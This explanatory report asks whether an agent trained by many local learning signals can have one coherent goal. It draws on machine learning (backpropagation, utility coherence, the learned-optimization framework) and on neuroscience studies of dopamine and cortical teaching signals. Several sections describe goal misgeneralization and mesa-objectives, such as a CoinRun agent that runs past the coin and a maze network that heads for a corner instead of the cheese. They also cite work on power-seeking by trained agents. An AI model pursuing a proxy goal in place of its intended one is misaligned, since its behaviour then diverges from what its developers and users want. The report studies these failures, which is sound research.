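# Can an agent trained by many local learning signals have one coherent goal?

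## What is a local learning signal, and what would count as one goal?

An agent is a system that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as a mouse, a chess program or a delivery robot. Many agents learn through learning signals, which are quantities that direct how part of a system changes so that it does better next time. Brains and current AI systems both use many of these signals. Different neurons and brain regions receive different signals, and developers train a single AI system on several measures of success, often in successive stages. Yet people tend to describe the animal or machine as if it wanted one thing.

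Whether such a description can be right depends on two questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the other. The first is whether the changes the signals cause during training all improve the same function or push the system in different directions. The second is whether the finished agent makes choices that fit together or acts as a collection of parts with their own aims.

Suppose a company trains a robot for an office building and wants it to deliver parcels, save battery and avoid people.

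### The vocabulary of learning

The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes, such as "at the lobby door, with 30% of the battery left, turn left". A reward is a number that scores what happened after an action, such as +10 for a delivered parcel. A loss is a number that scores an error, so lower is better. If the camera software estimates that a person is 2 metres away and the true distance is 3 metres, a squared-error loss gives 1. The software is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. If the gradient for a weight is 3, lowering that weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.03.

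The training objective is the function that the learning process improves. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, it is usually the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor (at 0.9, a parcel worth 10 counts for 9 if it is delivered one step later). Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the reward hypothesis, an assumption often made in this set-up that an agent's goal is to maximize accumulated reward. In this report, "goal" means what the trained agent itself pursues, as shown by its behaviour or its internal workings, which may or may not match the training objective.

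Suppose the robot delivers a parcel late. Working out which of its weights should change, and in which direction, is the problem of credit assignment. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares it to working out which moves won or lost a game of chess. Another survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), splits the problem into a spatial part, finding which parameters across the network contributed to the loss, and a temporal part, finding how parameters affected outputs at many later steps. For the robot, the spatial part might mean tracing the delay to the weights that made it misread a door sign, and the temporal part might mean tracing it to a wrong turn two minutes earlier.

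After the late delivery, the developers could send every part of the robot the same number, say −2, which is called a scalar signal. This is simple, but a part that did its job well receives the same −2 as the part that caused the delay. A vector signal gives each part its own number, such as −5 for the route planner and 0 for the camera. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, chemicals that the brain broadcasts to large groups of cells, work roughly like scalar signals. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2026 that learning this way is inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". His group has evidence from mice that neurons in the cortex also receive individual signals. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that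 global error signals can be useful but fall short on complex computation at the brain's scale, and that neuron-specific signals perform better.

A learning signal is local when it reaches only one part of the system, such as a neuron, a brain region or a network layer. Each entry of a vector signal is therefore local. A signal can be local regardless of where it comes from.

### One loss, many signals

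In a network with many layers, it is hard to tell how changing one connection will affect the behaviour of the whole. *Backpropagation and the brain*, by Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, describes this difficulty for the cortex. Backpropagation solves it in artificial networks. The algorithm runs the network forwards to get an output, computes the loss, then works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find how much each weight contributed to the loss.

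A chain of two weights shows how this works. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, so the middle value is 2 and the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the error is 1, and a loss of half the squared error is 0.5. The gradient for the second weight is the error times the value that entered it, 1 × 2 = 2. The error reaches the first weight by passing back through the second, so the first weight's gradient is the error times the second weight times the input, 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Lowering each weight by a hundredth of its gradient changes them to 1.97 and 2.98. The output falls to about 5.87 and the loss to about 0.38.

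The two weights received different numbers, but both came from one loss. A network with a billion weights receives a billion such signals at every update and still has a single training objective. *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape* (2014) formalizes this with a theorem that breaks backpropagation down into local learning algorithms. Each unit can then be treated as a small agent that minimizes its own loss. The error signals passed back from the output link these losses, so all the units share the goal of reducing the output error.

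The number of signals is therefore a poor guide to the number of objectives. A single signal can also cover several concerns, as when the company adds up points for parcels, battery and people and sends the robot only the total. The harder case is a robot whose camera learns from errors in spotting people, whose battery monitor learns from errors in predicting charge, and whose steering learns from deliveries. Nobody has combined those losses, so we would have to find out whether the updates serve any common function. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) considers a similar puzzle in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain where dopamine serves as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Each connection there adjusts using only the error available in its own region, yet the separate adjustments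 must somehow work together.

### Three things that "one goal" can mean

"One goal" can mean three things. The first is a single training objective, where every update in the learning process improves the same function. The second is that the agent's choices fit one utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Coherence is the degree to which choices across situations fit one stable set of preferences. The third is an internal aim, which an agent has when something inside it represents an aim and uses it to steer behaviour in many settings.

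Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw nearly the same distinctions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their "base objective" is the criterion training uses to select among possible systems. The "behavioral objective" is the objective an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior. The "mesa-objective" is the objective a trained system uses if it runs its own search over possible outputs or plans. An internal aim does not require such a search, because a target the network represents might guide its behavior without one.

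Coherence is easiest to see with numbers. Say the robot scores each trip at 10 for the parcel, minus 1 for each percentage point of battery, minus 3 for each close pass with a person. At midday three routes look like this:

| Route | Time | Battery | Close passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 min | 9% | 1 | −2 |
| Lobby | 4 min | 4% | 2 | 0 |
| Yard | 8 min | 7% | 0 | 3 |

The robot takes the yard. At night, with nobody about, the lobby scores 6 and the robot goes that way instead. The change of route is no sign of a divided agent, because the prices have stayed put: a close pass still costs as much as three points of battery. If the lobby has an even chance of being crowded or empty, its expected score is 3 and the robot should be indifferent between lobby and yard. A tester could look for that switching point in one building after another, and a coherent robot would reveal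 the same prices each time. (Only the ordering of options matters. As Abel and Ho note, two utility functions can assign quite different numbers and still express the same preferences.)

Now suppose the robot has three modules, parts that each learn from their own signal, and a majority vote settles every choice. The parcel module ranks routes by time, the battery module by charge used, and the people module by the number of close passes. With the corridor shut, the lobby beats the yard on time and battery. With the lobby shut, the yard beats the corridor on battery and people. With the yard shut, the corridor beats the lobby on time and people. So the robot prefers lobby to yard, yard to corridor, and corridor to lobby, and no assignment of one number to each route can represent those preferences. Someone who kept changing which route was shut could make the robot turn back again and again.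 Each module is coherent, and the cycle comes from arbitration, the process that turns the modules' outputs into one action.

Averaging can fail in a different way. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with two good paths to a big cheese, one that collects a small blue cheese on the way and one that collects a small pink one. The average of the two paths might lead straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that combined the goals before planning would collect all three cheeses.

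Some bad behaviour comes from false beliefs and has nothing to do with goals, divided or otherwise. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a pizza drone whose goal is fine but which sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

Any of the three kinds of unity can occur without the other two. After ten updates, a robot may have a single training objective and still bump around at random. A second robot, which follows a hand-written table listing the highest-scoring route for each combination of open doors, chooses coherently, but no learning process produced the table and nothing in the robot represents delivery. If the post room moves, this robot still drives to the old one. Psychologists run a similar test on animals. In the version Abel and Ho describe, experimenters move the water in a maze, and a rat that stops going to the old spot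 gives evidence of a goal and not merely a habit. A third robot stores the delivery address in a route planner and replans whenever the post room moves. If its developers trained its parts on unrelated losses, and how much it gives up to avoid a close pass varies wildly from day to day, it has an internal aim but neither a single training objective nor coherent choices.

Any behaviour counts as coherent if the utility function may depend on anything at all. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes an objection by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which starts from the observation that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which is trivially optimal for the objective "1 if the system does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise". The voting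 robot also counts as coherent if its utility function may value the lobby differently depending on which door is shut. So the claim that an agent's choices fit one utility function is informative only if we specify which outcomes the function may depend on, such as parcels, battery and close passes.

Even then, behaviour may not be enough to determine an agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that in a maze with no cheese, random wandering is as consistent with seeking cheese as any other behaviour. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. However, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural tests can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything, can freely redesign the environment, and can assume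 that the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in new settings. Those assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, which is a reason to examine their internal workings as well.

### Why a training objective need not become the agent's goal

Once training ends, an agent's actions depend on its weights and observations, and no longer on the training objective. Training selected those weights because they scored well in the situations that came up, and several goals may lead to the same actions in those situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would get the same reward there, and would behave differently only when they met a blue door. The delivery robot's goal would be ambiguous in the same way if every parcel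 in training went to the front desk. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the full set of goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training its "training-compatible goal set".

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned 10 points only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but does not pursue the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward.

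Their analysis of the agent's two components bears more directly on agents that learn from several signals. The critic learned to estimate future reward, and the actor learned to choose actions that scored well on the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, while the actor learned to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the positions to which the critic gave the highest values. One reward had produced two different proxies in one agent, and the difference did not show in the agent's behavior while the wall was solid.

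Feedback at test time does not necessarily correct the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting marked locations in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When a new partner visited the locations in the worst possible order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it observed its own rewards and penalties.

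A different training objective may reduce the risk. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case expected regret. Regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have received and the reward it did receive. Rare levels where two goals require different behavior have little effect on average reward, but they can determine the worst-case regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policies that the theorem covers.

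*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. The exceptions were not purely random, since the researchers could predict the outcome 82% of the time from three measurements, including the distance from the fork to the cheese.

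Halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced those channels' values with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. By editing a single value out of 32,768, they could often send the agent to a location they chose, though some locations didn't work. The network thus had an internal aim in a fairly literal sense. Training on a single reward had produced both this aim, which governed the agent's behaviour in some mazes, and a tendency to head for the corner, which prevailed in others.

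## What teaching signals does the brain use?

The researchers who trained the maze-solving network knew its reward because they had chosen it. Neuroscientists have to infer the brain's training objective from the signals that reach neurons, since nobody chose it, and the brain may have more than one objective. For about thirty years, the signal they have studied most has been dopamine.

### One error for the whole brain

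In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues published recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning that a flash of light preceded a bit of apple or juice. The neurons were in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain. As The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* recounts, the neurons at first fired at their usual rate when the light came on and faster when the juice arrived. After training, they fired faster at the light instead. If the juice then failed to come, their firing slowed.

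Temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists had already used to teach a program backgammon, predicts this pattern. The learner stores a value for each situation, which is its estimate of the discounted reward still to come. After each step it computes an error:

error = reward + (discount factor × value of the new situation) − value of the old situation

Suppose the juice is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Before training, every value is 0, so the juice produces an error of 10. After training, "light on" has a value of 10 because juice follows it directly. Nothing predicts the light, so its arrival produces an error of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The juice now produces an error of 10 − 10 = 0, and if it doesn't come, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. This is the reward prediction error, extended to include news about future reward as well as reward itself.

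On the classic account, every dopamine neuron carries this one number. The anatomy seems suited to broadcasting a single signal, since the axon of one dopamine neuron branches through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. A single signal also seems suited to making choices, because an animal that must pick between food and water has to compare them on a common scale.

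There is also evidence that the brain's wiring carries out the subtraction. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* is a recent study of the circuit between the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) and the dopamine neurons that supply it. When researchers stimulated the accumbens cells for long periods, the dopamine response settled below its baseline, and faster stimulation lowered it further. The equation gives the same result. If the value stays at 10, each step produces an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and if it stays at 20, the error is −2.

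### Different estimates of the same reward

Dopamine neurons that respond to reward differ in how much reward they predict. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 10 half the time and no reward otherwise. If positive and negative errors of the same size change a neuron's estimate equally, the estimate settles at the average, 5. If positive errors change it three times as much as negative ones, it settles at 7.5, where the upward and downward changes balance on average. With the weights reversed, it settles at 2.5. Together, these "optimistic" and "pessimistic" neurons represent the whole spread of possible rewards, whereas in the classic account they represent only the average.

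AI researchers call this distributional reinforcement learning, and it improved their agents' scores on Atari games. Recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice are consistent with it. Among 16 dopamine neurons in one mouse, the same small reward raised the firing of some and lowered the firing of others. Neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors also required a larger reward before their firing rose above baseline. The classic model does not produce this relationship, even with random noise added. The neurons could still serve one objective, since they differ only in how they estimate the same reward.

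Discounting is a harder case. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reported that prediction errors in rats have the longest time horizon in the ventral striatum, a shorter one in the dorsomedial striatum (the upper inner part) and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum (the upper outer part). Two 2025 papers in *Nature*, one led by Paul Masset and the other by Margarida Sousa, reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards differently. Such differences can greatly change a reward's value. A reward of 10 that is ten steps away has a value of about 9 at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 0.01 at a factor of 0.5.

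Strictly speaking, two discount factors define two objectives, because they can rank the same options differently. Suppose one unit discounts at 0.9, another at 0.5, and the agent acts on the average of their values. It can take a reward of 8 now or 10 one step later. Waiting has the higher value for the first unit (9 against 8), but the immediate reward has the higher value for the second (8 against 5) and on average (8 against 7). If both rewards are five steps further away, each unit's ranking stays the same, but the larger reward now has the higher average value, by about 2.7 to 2.5. An agent like this would plan to wait for the larger reward, then switch to the smaller one as the rewards drew near.

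Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model from many temporal-difference learning units, each with its own discount factor. The whole model discounted hyperbolically, meaning more steeply over short delays than long ones, and this kind of discounting produces preference reversals. So an agent made of individually consistent parts can make choices that fit no single set of preferences over time.

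How far this applies to real brains depends on what the regional differences are. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, explain several of them with one factor, the rate at which learned values decay. If they are right, the regions may all predict the same thing but forget learned values at different rates.

### Errors where there is no reward

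Some dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward. In the fruit fly, roughly 20 types of dopamine neuron supply different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* points out that the mammalian brain increasingly looks similar. Some mammalian dopamine neurons respond to novelty, threat or movement, and these types often supply different parts of the striatum.

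A response to novelty or movement need not be a prediction error, though, and need not teach anything. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues looked for a true prediction error where the reward prediction error should be zero. They presented 14 rats with neutral cues in fixed pairs: cue A always came before cue B, and C before D. No food was offered, so there was no reward to predict.

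Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum nevertheless rose at each cue. The responses shrank with repetition, as a novelty signal would, but the responses to B and D shrank faster and further than those to A and C. The researchers then reversed the order of the pairs in five more rats. The response to B and D returned at once, although these cues were no newer than A and C. It also returned when a cue followed the wrong partner. The signal therefore depended on whether the preceding cue had predicted the present one.

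The rats later used what they had learned to find food. Costa and colleagues paired B with food, and the rats then checked the food port more during A than during C, even though food had never followed A directly. When the researchers inactivated the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the rats no longer made this inference but still preferred B to D. Learning which cue follows which is a different objective from getting food, but it can produce knowledge that helps an animal get food.

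These are recordings, so they don't establish that dopamine caused the learning about neutral cues. Costa and colleagues cite earlier work in which briefly activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons affected this kind of learning.

### A signal that favours repetition

The clearest causal evidence for a second type of dopamine error comes from mice that learned to sort sounds. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained each mouse to poke its nose into a central port, which set off a burst of overlapping tones. The mouse could then collect a reward at one side port if most of the tones were low (5 to 10 kHz), or at the other if most were high (20 to 40 kHz).

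The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, it rose after rewards and fell when an expected reward did not come, as the classic account predicts. In the tail of the striatum, at the rear, dopamine depended little on the outcome of a trial and rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere.

Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this second signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action predicted from its situation. Suppose a mouse has gone left after half of the low sounds. If it goes left again, the error is 0.5. Once it has learned to go left nine times in ten, the same movement gives an error of only 0.1.

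The recordings were consistent with this account. The dopamine response to movement shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the familiar movement produced a larger response again. Making the reward bigger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on the response to movement. Alternative explanations, in which the signal tracks novelty, salience or just movement, did not match the whole pattern.

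To test whether the signal matters for learning, the team destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum in nine mice. These mice learned more slowly than five control mice and their performance peaked lower, though they took no longer to move between ports.

The team then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain. They did this at the moment of choice, on trials where the sound pointed to the opposite side. Over a session the mice became biased towards that side. The stimulation did not make them more likely to choose it on the same trial, which suggests that it affected learning rather than driving the movement. Releasing dopamine in the tail when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and neither did releasing it in the ventral striatum at the moment of choice. The mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they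 received the stimulation in the tail, so they do not seem to have experienced it as a reward.

The natural dopamine signal had similar effects. After a larger response in the tail of the striatum, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice on the next trial, and its path to the port was more like the previous one.

Action prediction errors strengthen whatever the animal just did, so an animal cannot learn from them alone which actions are worth taking. Greenstreet and colleagues showed this with simulated agents. An agent that learned only from action prediction errors kept going left and right equally often, as it had at the start. An agent that learned only from reward prediction errors mastered the task. An agent that used both learned faster than the reward-only agent, but the advantage appeared only once reward had made its choices fairly consistent, so that it had choices worth repeating.

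Control also seems to pass from one system to the other. When the team silenced neurons in the tail early in training, the mice's choices did not change significantly. The effect of silencing grew steadily once the mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time. In fully trained mice, inactivating the tail impaired performance, while inactivating the dorsomedial striatum did not.

The action prediction error helps the animal pursue reward, even though it contains no information about reward, because it copies behaviour that reward has already shaped. It preserves that behaviour whether or not the reward continues. Greenstreet and colleagues consider this stability useful because it protects good habits from short-term fluctuations. In the corresponding region of the primate brain, learned responses can last for more than 100 days without reinforcement. But if the rewards change permanently,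 the two systems will favour different actions, and whether the animal behaves as though it had one goal will depend on which system controls its choice.

### Opposite signals from one objective

Signals can also look opposed when there is no conflict behind them, as with the neuron-specific signals that Mark Harnett's group found in the mouse cortex. To recognize a teaching signal for a particular neuron, an experimenter has to know whether more activity in that neuron would help or hurt, and nobody knows this for natural behaviour. Valerio Francioni, who led the experiments, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that even with a recording of someone's brain during piano practice, he would not know which neurons to alter to make the person play better.

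Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved the problem by assigning the neurons their roles. (The figures below come from this preprint; *Nature* published the study in February 2026.) In each of six mice, they selected eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and randomly divided them into two equal groups. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the neurons' activity. Activity in the "P+" group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the "P−" group turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water.

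Success depended on the average activity of the P+ neurons minus that of the P− neurons. With four neurons in each group, one extra unit of activity in a P+ neuron raises this difference by a quarter of a unit, and one in a P− neuron lowers it by the same amount. The gradient therefore has opposite signs for the two groups. A scalar signal would push all the neurons in the same direction, while a vector signal could increase activity in one group and decrease it in the other.

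The mice improved over two weeks of training. Their P+ neurons kept up their activity while their P− neurons became quieter.

The researchers looked for the teaching signal in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input. Activity in a dendrite usually rises and falls with activity in the cell body, so they fitted a line to that relationship and measured how far each dendritic event fell above or below it. These deviations held a little information about how the task was going. A simple classifier could use deviations from the two seconds after the outcome to distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. With deviations from the two seconds before the outcome, it could distinguish trials about to succeed from those about to fail with 57% accuracy.

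The direction of the deviations is stronger evidence. While the pattern was turning towards the target, dendritic activity was relatively high in P+ neurons and relatively low in P− neurons. While it was turning away, the relationship reversed. This was true in all six mice, and it still held when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions. When they then activated inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which dampen the dendrites, the opposed signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

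The experimenters set one objective, and it required opposite changes in the two groups of neurons. Opposite signs among local learning signals are therefore not evidence of conflicting objectives, though someone who saw only these recordings might think they were.

Francioni and colleagues leave open to what extent the dendritic activity is a teaching signal. It might instead be part of the moment-to-moment computation that produces the right activity, rather than a signal for changing connections. The suppression experiment does not settle this, because the inhibition continued throughout the task and could have disturbed either process. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, while standard backpropagation sends back the error itself. Their origin is unknown, but Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates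 hierarchical credit assignment* that feedback from other cortical areas supplies them.

### Pieces of one error, or several objectives?

If opposed signals in the cortex can come from one objective, perhaps the varied signals in the dopamine system can too. Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues developed a model in which they do, after recording dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on both sides of a corridor, and a mouse earned a reward by turning at the end towards the side with more towers. As the mice ran, some dopamine neurons responded to towers, some to position and some to the direction of view. When the reward came, most of the neurons responded similarly.

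The vector prediction error model assumes that each dopamine neuron receives only part of the information the brain uses to estimate value. Suppose one neuron receives information about the towers and another about position. A new tower raises the expected reward by 3, and a step down the corridor raises it by 1. The first neuron signals an error of 3 and the second an error of 1. Each neuron looks specialized, but their errors add up to the classic prediction error of 4. At the end of the maze, both neurons respond to the reward because it enters both calculations.

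A tower on the side with more towers so far makes a correct turn more likely, while one on the other side makes it less likely. The model therefore predicts that the neurons respond more to the first kind of tower, a difference that a simple response to towers would not produce. The researchers found this difference when they reanalyzed their recordings from 20 mice.

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere et al., 2025) reports a related kind of partial error, based on only some of the useful information. Forty mice were trained to turn a wheel according to whether an image appeared on the left or the right of a screen, and 30 reached at least 70% accuracy. Some mice linked both images to the correct response. Others linked only one and made the opposite choice whenever that image was absent, which works just as well. In these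 one-sided mice, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum responded to the image they had linked to a choice and not to the other, even when they were equally accurate on both. A dopamine signal based on all the useful information would have responded to both. A mouse's bias in the first days of training predicted which strategy it would use weeks later. The same kind of reward, acting through partial errors, thus led different mice to different policies with similar scores.

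However, the vector model does not easily explain the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum. The model gives every neuron a share of the reward, but the signal Greenstreet and colleagues measured there hardly responds to reward. Daw and Witten's group propose the model mainly to explain differences between neighbouring neurons, and accept that distant regions may have signals with separate functions.

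Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, try to explain even the action prediction error with one objective. In their theory, dopamine serves to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy, which slowly comes to match the animal's habits. The penalty is a constant, τ, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If a mouse goes left 90% of the time and its default is 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Once the default has risen to 80%, the divergence is about 0.04. The penalty therefore fades as a habit forms, both in this example and in their simulations, much as dopamine in the tail faded with practice.

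The same objective is meant to let the brain learn separate values for separate rewards, such as two kinds of juice, and then combine them. Adding the values can go wrong because each one assumes the animal will go on to do whatever is best for that one juice, and the animal can't do both. In one of Mahajan and Seymour's examples, the left path is worth 3.5 and the right path 4.5, but adding separately learned values gives 5 for both. With the penalty in place, a different rule for combining the values gives exactly the right policy for the combined reward.

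This exactness requires combining the two rewards with a "soft maximum", which lies close to the better reward rather than to their average. With equal weights and τ = 1, rewards of 10 and 0 combine to about 9.3, where an ordinary average would give 5. Mahajan and Seymour report that the rule can fit human choices poorly when people are explicitly trying to maximize a weighted sum. So their theory supplies a single objective, but people may not pursue it when asked to weigh rewards against each other.

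The opposing view is that the brain has several training objectives. Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed in 2016 that the brain trains different areas with different cost functions (another name for losses), and that these change as the animal develops. The errors about neutral cues fit this idea well, since predicting the next cue is a reasonable objective for an area that models the world. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the action prediction error as the signal of a separate system, which would also fit. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose a milder division in which the brain learns one value for food and another for water, then weights them by current hunger and thirst. Their model predicts that individual dopamine neurons will carry errors about some types of reward more than others.

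Any of these theories can become too flexible to test. Vijay Namboodiri, a critic of the reward prediction error theory, told The Transmitter that the theory "could literally fit everything" with the right choice of inputs. In the rival model he developed with colleagues, dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the causes of a meaningful event. They report that this model did better than the classic one in 11 experiments. Joe Paton, whose group ran the same tests, replied that most of the results fit other versions of the reward prediction error. The claim that all dopamine serves one objective, like the claim that an agent maximizes a utility function, is informative only if the theory specifies in advance what the objective may contain.

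### How experiments could decide

An effect called blocking could be used to test whether different cues share a teaching signal. If a light already predicts food perfectly, an animal that is then given the light together with a new tone learns little about the tone, because there is no error left to learn from. This explanation assumes that the light and tone share an error signal. If separate signals train the responses to sights and sounds, the light cannot cancel the error for the tone, and the animal should learn about the tone as though the light were absent. Researchers could first map which cues share a dopamine signal, then check whether those cues block each other. The results would show whether the brain combines the components of a vector signal before using them to change connections. They would tell us more about how the brain divides up its learning than about what the learning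 is for, because separate errors about the same food would not amount to separate goals.

Recordings from the tail of the striatum alone cannot distinguish Greenstreet and colleagues' separate system from Mahajan and Seymour's single objective, since both predict a signal that fades with practice and does not depend on reward. If the single objective penalizes departures from habit, a situation should have a lower value while the best action in it is still unfamiliar. For a reward of 1, with τ = 1 and the divergences above, the value would rise from about 0.63 to 0.96 as the habit formed, even though the reward and the mouse's choices stayed the same. If habits belong to a separate system, the value should stay at 1 throughout. Measuring dopamine responses to cues in the ventral striatum, which reflect predicted value, could test these predictions.

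Mahajan and Seymour describe a result that would count against their theory. Suppose an animal learns to obtain two juices, and the experimenter keeps changing which one is worth pursuing. If the animal learns each value only from what it is currently doing, pursuing the second juice will distort its estimate of the first, and it will be slow to switch back. In their theory, both values stay intact. The task needs at least two steps because all the candidate learning rules make the same prediction in a one-step task. Many of the existing experiments on multiple rewards have only one step.

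## When do many local updates serve one training objective?

Recordings alone may never show whether the brain's many errors are parts of one objective. But the designers of an artificial system know every update rule, so they can often work out the answer mathematically.

### The symmetry test

Suppose a system has two adjustable numbers, x and y, and each moves to lower its own loss. We can test whether both could be following a single loss by changing y slightly and measuring how much x's gradient changes, then doing the same with x and y swapped. These two rates of change are called cross-derivatives. If both updates follow a single loss, the rates must be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. A network with a thousand weights has a thousand-by-thousand matrix of these rates, and if the weights follow a single loss, the matrix must be symmetric,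 meaning that each entry equals its mirror image across the diagonal.

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) use this fact as a test. If two mirrored entries differ at some point, the updates are not the gradient of any function around that point. Conversely, smooth updates that pass the test everywhere are the gradient of some function.

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) applies the same test to systems whose parts have different losses. The table shows three small cases. In all three, x starts at 3 and y at 1, and each takes one step of 0.1 times its gradient.

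| x lowers | y lowers | x's gradient | y's gradient | Cross-derivatives | New x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x − y)²/2 | (x − y)²/2 | x − y | y − x | −1 and −1 | 2.8 and 1.2 |
| (x − y)²/2 | (x + y)²/2 | x − y | x + y | −1 and 1 | 2.8 and 0.6 |
| xy | −xy | y | −x | 1 and −1 | 2.9 and 1.3 |

In the top row, x and y share a loss. It falls from 2 to 1.28 in one step, and x and y eventually converge to 2.

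In the middle row, x moves towards y while y moves towards −x. The cross-derivatives differ, so no shared loss exists. Yet x² + y² always falls, here from 10 to 8.2. Half its rate of change is x(−x + y) + y(−x − y), which simplifies to −(x² + y²) because the xy terms cancel. The pair spirals in to zero, where both losses are at their minimum. Even so, x's loss rises from 2 to 2.42 in the first step, because y moves away faster than x follows.

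In the bottom row, x² + y² stays constant if the steps are tiny, so the point (x, y) circles forever. (With steps of 0.1, x² + y² grows by 1% each step, and the point spirals outwards.) Each number always moves in the direction that lowers its own loss, yet the pair keeps returning to where it started. That could not happen if both moves were lowering the same loss.

Letcher and colleagues prove that any such matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which mirrored entries have opposite signs. The top row is purely symmetric and the bottom row purely antisymmetric. The middle row has both parts, so it turns and shrinks.

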